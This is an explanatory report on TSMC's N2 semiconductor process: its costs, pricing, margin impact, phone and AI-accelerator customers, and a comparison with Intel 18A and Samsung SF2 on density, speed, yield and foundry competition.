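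An N2 wafer has room for about 640 dies of 100 mm², which would cost $47 each before yield losses if the wafer cost $30,000. On 3 nm, the same design would take up 115 mm² and about 550 dies would fit. Each would cost $36 if the wafer cost $20,000, or $47 if it cost $26,000. Yields of 70 percent on N2 and 80 percent on 3 nm, for example, would raise the cost of a working N2 die by another 14 percent relative to 3 nm.

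Prices may rise again in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, relayed a report of a 5 to 10 percent increase on advanced processes. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered would pay another 10 to 15 percent. 董 reported an increase of 5 to 10 percent for N2, N3 and N5 by early 2027, after a rise of up to 15 percent on some N3 orders in 2026. The Korean report relayed by 金融界 gives an increase of 6 to 8 percent in the first quarter. These reports probably describe overlapping plans, so the increases should not be added together. If N3 prices have risen more than N2 prices, the price gap has narrowed, which makes N2 more attractive.

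### Why N2 lowers TSMC's margin

Even at these prices, N2 is less profitable for TSMC than its older processes. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which TSMC attributed mainly to the increase in N2 production. In July it had forecast that N2 would lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. Improvements elsewhere offset part of that reduction.

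The main reason is the cost of new equipment, which TSMC writes off over several years whether or not the lines are full. In January it said that N2 capacity requires substantially more investment than the same amount of N3 capacity.

The forecast allows a rough estimate of N2's own margin. In the third quarter N2 made up about 6.7 percent of total revenue (8 percent of the 84 percent that comes from wafers). For that share to lower the company's margin by 3 points, N2's margin must be about 45 points below that of the rest of the business, or around 25 percent. A reduction of 4 points would put it near 11 percent. Both estimates are imprecise because they apply a half-year forecast to a single quarter. They suggest that N2 was already covering its production costs but was far from TSMC's usual profitability. N3, which entered volume production in late 2022, was due to reach the company's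 average margin only in the second half of 2026.

### Phone chips

Apple was the first large customer. Its A20 Pro phone processor arrived in September 2026. That timing fits TSMC's accounts, which show inventory building up in the first half of the year and N2's share of revenue jumping in the third quarter.

Comparing the A20 Pro's die with the A19 Pro's also partly tests the density claim. The A19 Pro uses N3P, which TSMC rates as 4 percent denser than N3E, the baseline for the N2 claim. An unchanged design moving from N3P to N2 should therefore shrink by about 10 percent (1.04/1.15 ≈ 0.90), not the 13 percent implied by TSMC's headline figure. Apple also changes its processor cores, graphics and caches from year to year, which affects the die's area. A block that Apple carried over unchanged would give a better measurement than the whole die.

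Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply most makers of high-end Android phones, were likely to choose N2P instead, according to TrendForce (2025), which relayed a *Commercial Times* report. For Qualcomm this was an industry expectation, but MediaTek had confirmed part of it. In September 2025 MediaTek announced that it had taped out a flagship phone chip on TSMC's 2 nm technology, meaning that it had handed over the finished design for manufacture. It expected volume production in late 2026. The performance gains it quoted were the ones TSMC gives for N2P.

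### AI chips

AMD was an early N2 customer for data-centre chips. In April 2025 it announced that Venice, its next server processor, was the first high-performance computing chip taped out on N2. Its MI450 series of AI accelerators also uses N2, but only for some dies. In January 2026 AMD described the MI455X as a package of twelve chiplets, small dies that work together as one chip. The compute dies use N2, and those that handle memory and connections use 3 nm.

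This division makes sense because memory and connection circuits shrink little on N2, so moving them there would add cost for little benefit. Keeping the compute dies small also helps yield.

AMD combines Venice and the MI455X in a rack-sized system called Helios, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one gigawatt of MI450-series accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026. These product plans are firm, but they do not show how many chips AMD has delivered, and TSMC does not break down N2 revenue by customer or type of chip in its accounts.

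From the second to the third quarter, estimated N2 revenue rose by about $2.1 billion, while TSMC's revenue from all smartphone chips rose by about $1.0 billion. The difference could come from server and AI chips made on N2, or from phone customers switching from 3 nm to N2, which would raise N2 revenue more than smartphone revenue.

Most leading accelerators of 2026 still use 3 nm, including Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200. By the same estimation method, TSMC's 3 nm revenue grew by about $2.8 billion in the third quarter, more than its N2 revenue did. The company is adding 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and Wei told an analyst in April that high-performance computing and AI were driving the demand. TechNode reported that orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could raise 3 nm capacity to 180,000 wafers a month by the fourth quarter, almost twice the figure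 it gave for 2 nm.

Nvidia may never use N2 for a leading accelerator. The *Commercial Times* report that TrendForce relayed in November 2025 named Feynman, the generation after Rubin, as the likely first product on A16. An earlier report listed Nvidia among the adopters of 2 nm, but it may have counted A16 as part of that generation. 董's statement that Apple and Nvidia have booked nearly all of N2 and N3 combines the two processes, so it does not show whether Nvidia has booked any N2 capacity. If Nvidia chooses A16, it will still compete with N2 customers for capacity, since TSMC makes both in the same fabs.

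The other plans are less certain. 董 reported that Intel would buy N2X wafers for Nova Lake, a desktop processor due in early 2027. N2X itself is not due until 2027, so a launch that early would more likely depend on N2 or N2P. According to the June 2025 report that TrendForce relayed, the large cloud companies were expected to follow AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom onto 2 nm within two years, but the report did not identify specific chips.

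Cost will limit how many companies make that move. The same report put the cost of developing one 2 nm chip at $725 million. Spread over ten million phone processors, that is about $73 each, more than the $47 estimated for the silicon of a 100 mm² die. Spread over one million accelerators, it is $725 each, a small part of a data-centre accelerator's price. Customers also need two to three years to design a product for a process this complex and another one or two to ramp it up, Wei said in January. A cloud company that wants a custom N2 accelerator in 2028 would therefore have had to start by about 2025.

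## How Intel 18A and Samsung SF2 compare

Intel's 18A and Samsung's SF2 are alternatives to N2 for 2 nm-class chips, and both also use gate-all-around transistors. Until the first products went on sale around the start of 2026, outsiders could compare the three processes only on paper. TechInsights made the best-known estimates of logic transistor density in early 2025: 313 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for N2, 238 for 18A and 231 for SF2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*.

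### Density on paper

TechInsights had no 2 nm chips to measure. Jones explained that for N2 and SF2, its analysts started with 3 nm chips they had taken apart. They calculated the density of the smallest logic cells from the spacings they found, then scaled it by the improvement each foundry had announced for 2 nm. The N2 estimate therefore depends on TSMC's density claim and can't be used to check it. For 18A, the analysts estimated the spacings instead.

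The estimates also cover only high-density cells. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nearly all fast processors mix these with larger, faster cells, and that nobody outside the companies knew how the larger cells compared.

Memory narrows N2's lead further. Intel's high-density SRAM cell measures 0.021 µm², the same as TSMC's, according to LaPedus. Bits&Chips' *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* gave N2 a smaller cell, but it used the doubtful figure of 0.0175 µm². Suppose a 100 mm² chip on 18A has TSMC's standard mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, and only the logic shrinks on N2. Its new area is

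50 × 238/313 + 30 + 20 ≈ 88 mm².

N2's 32 percent lead in logic cells becomes a lead of about 14 percent for the whole chip.

Even the logic comparison is uneven because 18A has backside power and N2 does not, as Tom's Hardware cautioned in *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC's competing N2 tech*. Cell density is calculated as if cells filled all the area. In practice, designers leave gaps where the wiring is too crowded, and backside power relieves the crowding. If cells filled 90 percent of the area on 18A and 80 percent on N2 (illustrative figures), the densities would be 214 and 250 MTr/mm², and N2's lead in logic would fall to 17 percent.

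### Speed on paper

Jones ranked 18A first for performance, N2 second and SF2 third. No processor had been made on all three, so he extrapolated from an older one. Apple's A9 phone processor came in two versions, one made by Samsung at 14 nm and one by TSMC at 16 nm, and they performed identically. Jones gave both processes a score of 1 and multiplied it by the speed gain each company had announced at every later node. He put Intel on the same scale by comparing its 10 nm processors with AMD's, which TSMC made at 7 nm. *Intel's 18A Node Outperforms TSMC N2 and Samsung SF2* reports his scores as 2.53 for 18A, 2.27 for N2 and 2.19 for SF2. 18A is therefore 11 percent ahead of N2, and N2 is 4 percent ahead of SF2.

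Jones said that later chips had confirmed his extrapolations at three nodes for Samsung and TSMC and at two for Intel. Tom's Hardware still called the method debatable. Companies choose the test circuits behind their announced gains, and any exaggeration compounds from node to node. If one company overstated its gain by 2 percent at each of the five steps from 16 nm to 2 nm, its final score would be about 10 percent too high (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). That error would be more than twice N2's lead over SF2 and nearly as large as 18A's lead over N2. The link between Intel and AMD is weaker still, because it compares two companies' processor designs as well as their manufacturing processes.

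For power, Jones compared only Samsung and TSMC. He thought their 3 nm processes used nearly the same amount. In moving from 3 nm to 2 nm, TSMC announced a 30 percent reduction and Samsung 25 percent. If their 3 nm processes were equal, an N2 chip would use about 7 percent less power than the same chip on SF2 (0.70/0.75 ≈ 0.93).

### Intel 18A

Intel calls its nanosheet transistors RibbonFETs and its backside wiring PowerVia. A tall, thin connection runs from the side of each transistor's contact down to the power wires on the back. In *Clash of the Foundries*, Patel and Koch (2024) explain that this connection is easier to manufacture than the direct one TSMC chose for A16, but still takes up some of the cell's height.

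Patel and Koch estimated that backside power lowers the power use of high-performance designs by roughly 15 to 20 percent. It also lets a foundry space the lowest signal wires further apart, which makes them cheaper to pattern. Intel used part of the benefit to widen this spacing on 18A, and Patel and Koch expected the process's density to be closer to that of 3 nm processes than 2 nm ones.

Intel compares 18A with Intel 3, its last FinFET process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists 18 percent higher speed at 0.75 volts and 25 percent at 1.1 volts, 36 to 38 percent lower power, and 1.3 times the density. The speed gain grows with voltage, which is expected with backside power because a chip draws more current at higher voltages and loses more in its power wiring. N2's speed gain over N3E hardly changes with voltage. Intel's percentages are larger than TSMC's, but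 the two companies use different baseline processes, so the percentages can't be used to tell whether 18A or N2 is faster.

Backside power did not help Intel shrink its SRAM cells. In the paper that LaPedus described, Intel said that putting PowerVias inside a cell would make it significantly larger. The high-density cell still shrank by 12 percent, and the high-current cell shrank by 23 percent to 0.023 µm². Intel can use sheets of different widths for neighbouring transistors in a cell, which helps the memory work at low voltage.

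The first 18A product is Panther Lake, a laptop processor. According to Harold's *Panther Lake lands on 18A*, Intel makes the processor's main die at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, and planned to ship the first versions in late 2025 and more in January 2026. A server processor, Clearwater Forest, was to follow in the first half of 2026.

### Samsung SF2

Samsung has made gate-all-around chips since 2022, longer than Intel or TSMC, but its early products gave it little practice with large, complex dies. Patel and Koch report that it followed the cryptocurrency-mining chip, which had no SRAM, with a watch processor smaller than 20 mm². The Exynos 2500 was its first phone processor with gate-all-around transistors. The Exynos 2600, which TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* examined in a Galaxy S26+, was its first on SF2.

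The Exynos 2600 was also the first 2 nm phone processor from any company, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones*. Apple did not announce its first 2 nm chip, the M6 for computers, until 25 August 2026, according to MacRumors' *2nm Articles*.

Being first to 2 nm was easier for Samsung because SF2 is a modest step. Samsung used to call the process SF3P, treating it as an improved version of its 3 nm process. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) found that SF2 looks more like an evolution of SF3 than a large advance, and put its yield at 50 to 60 percent. Samsung also moved the modem out of the Exynos 2600's main die, a change from its earlier phone processors. Backside power is due in 2027 in a later version, SF2Z, and Samsung claims it will increase speed by 8 percent, cut power by 15 percent and reduce area by 7 percent.

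### What teardowns found in 2026

Teardowns have confirmed the main features of 18A. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) found that the transistors have four stacked nanosheets and receive power from the back of the chip.

A chip can be less dense than its process allows. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, reported that the lowest wires in Panther Lake have a pitch of 36 nm, although 18A supports 32 nm. They attributed this to Intel's heavy use of high-performance cells. The measurement fits Intel's disclosed cell heights of 160 nm for high-density cells (5 × 32 nm) and 180 nm for high-performance cells (5 × 36 nm).

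Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from two common circuits, giving 60 percent of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40 percent to a flip-flop, which stores one bit. By this measure, the latest process from the Chinese foundry SMIC reaches about 114 MTr/mm², which they say is 38 percent below 18A's high-density cells. That implies about 184 for 18A, well below TechInsights' figure of 238. The high-performance cells that fill much of Panther Lake reach about 164.

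N2 also scores lower on this measure than in TechInsights' estimates, so the lower numbers for 18A do not put it further behind. Ahmad and Wagner give a combined density of 460 MTr/mm² for an AMD accelerator that stacks an N2 die on an N3P die. If N2's logic is 15 to 20 percent denser than N3E's, and N3P's is 4 percent denser, then N2 accounts for about 242 to 247 of the total. That is roughly a third more than 18A's 184, almost the same lead as in TechInsights' estimates.

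The two firms therefore agree on the ratio between N2 and 18A but not on the absolute densities. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both N2 figures probably depend on TSMC's announced gains. TechInsights based its July 2026 comparison on teardowns of Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600, but gave only expectations for Apple's 2 nm chips. No measurement of N2's logic density appears to be public yet.

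Finished chips also haven't shown which process is fastest. TechInsights' *Intel's Panther Lake Reclaims Process Leadership with 18A Node* (2026) credits the laptop chip's competitiveness to new processor cores, graphics and packaging as well as 18A. A fair test would need the same processor made on both 18A and N2, as Apple's A9 was once made on two different processes.

### Yield and price

*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that 18A's yield had reached 70 percent. For a 1 cm² die, that would mean about 0.36 defects per cm², compared with 0.60 for SF2 at a 55 percent yield. But neither yield was reported with a die size, and Panther Lake's main die and the Exynos 2600 may differ in area. TSMC has published no product yield for N2, so the evidence for its yield advantage is its test-chip results and its record at earlier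 nodes.

Low yield and density limit how much Samsung can gain from a lower wafer price. Suppose that a 100 mm² chip on N2 has TSMC's standard mixture, and that SF2 matches N2 in everything except logic. By TechInsights' densities, the chip would take up about 118 mm² on SF2. If N2 yields 70 percent (an illustrative figure), SF2 yields 55 percent and an N2 wafer costs $30,000, a working chip costs the same on both when an SF2 wafer costs

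$30,000 × (0.55/0.70) / 1.18 ≈ $20,000.

Samsung would need to charge a third less per wafer to match TSMC. If it raised its yield to 70 percent, it could match TSMC at about $25,400 per wafer. Jones argued in 2025 that a $30,000 N2 wafer would put strong pressure on customers to try Samsung and Intel. Judging by these figures, Samsung's yield will probably largely determine whether they can save money by doing so.

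In early 2025 the consultant Mark Webb told LaPedus that 18A would not be cost-competitive that year or the next because Intel's volumes were too low. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel has since cut 18A's costs by 40 percent, but its foundry business was still losing money heavily in the third quarter of 2026.

### Capacity and location

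TSMC's shortage gives both rivals an opening. TechInsights put TSMC's lead times at more than a year. A customer that can't get N2 wafers may accept a larger or less efficient chip from Samsung, which has a new fab to fill in Taylor, Texas.

Intel and Samsung can also offer production in the United States sooner. Intel already makes 18A chips in Arizona, years before TSMC is due to make N2 there. That may matter more than density to a customer who is worried about an earthquake or a conflict around Taiwan, or who is under political pressure to buy American. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake on Intel 18A* describes Panther Lake as a signal to governments as well as to the industry.

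### Outside customers

Samsung has the clearest order for an AI chip. It agreed to make Tesla's next-generation AI chips in Taylor in a deal worth $16.5 billion, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). In July 2026, a Samsung engineer posted that the company's version of AI5, a Tesla chip for self-driving systems, had taped out on Samsung's latest 2 nm process, but he deleted the post after news reports about it, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026).

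Tesla kept TSMC as a supplier for AI5. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, noted that TSMC's version had taped out several months before Samsung's. With two suppliers, Tesla depends less on the yield of Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, wrote in October that Taylor's yield and output would affect both AI5's delivery schedule and possible 2 nm orders from Broadcom.

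Intel announced its first outside 18A customer on 18 November 2026. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan did not name the customer, and technology chief Pushkar Ranade then said it had chosen 18A-P, an improved version, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) reported that 18A-P has been in risk production since June and that Intel has not disclosed the order's size or a production date. It is not known whether the customer's product is an AI chip.

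On the same day, Microsoft agreed to use EMIB, Intel's method of connecting several dies in one package, for chips that Microsoft designs itself. This separate deal includes no order for 18A wafers, and it may help TSMC. Asked about EMIB in July, C.C. Wei said that TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and that outside packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers.

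### How long it takes to change foundry

In the same TSMC earnings call, an analyst noted that several American companies were engaging with Samsung and Intel. Wei replied that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". He said a customer needs about five years to learn the technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and then ramp up production. He argued that technology, manufacturing and customer trust matter more in winning orders than government support or a rival's profits from memory chips.

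Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound difficult, and five years is the upper end of the three to five he gave in January. But his reasons are sound. A chip's layout follows one foundry's design rules, so a customer that switches foundries has to redo much of the physical design and test it again. Intel and Samsung also can't easily match customers' trust in TSMC, because they sell processors that compete with those of many potential customers.

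The Tesla order shows that a company can use a second foundry without giving up the first, if it is willing to pay for two versions of a chip. Wei's timetable can start before a contract is signed. Intel's unnamed customer may already have spent years on test chips and could reach volume production well before 2031. But a design started on 18A or SF2 now would reach volume production around 2029 or later by Wei's January estimate, after TSMC's A14 is due. New customers for Intel and Samsung would therefore take more business from A14 than from N2, apart from projects already under way, such as AI5.
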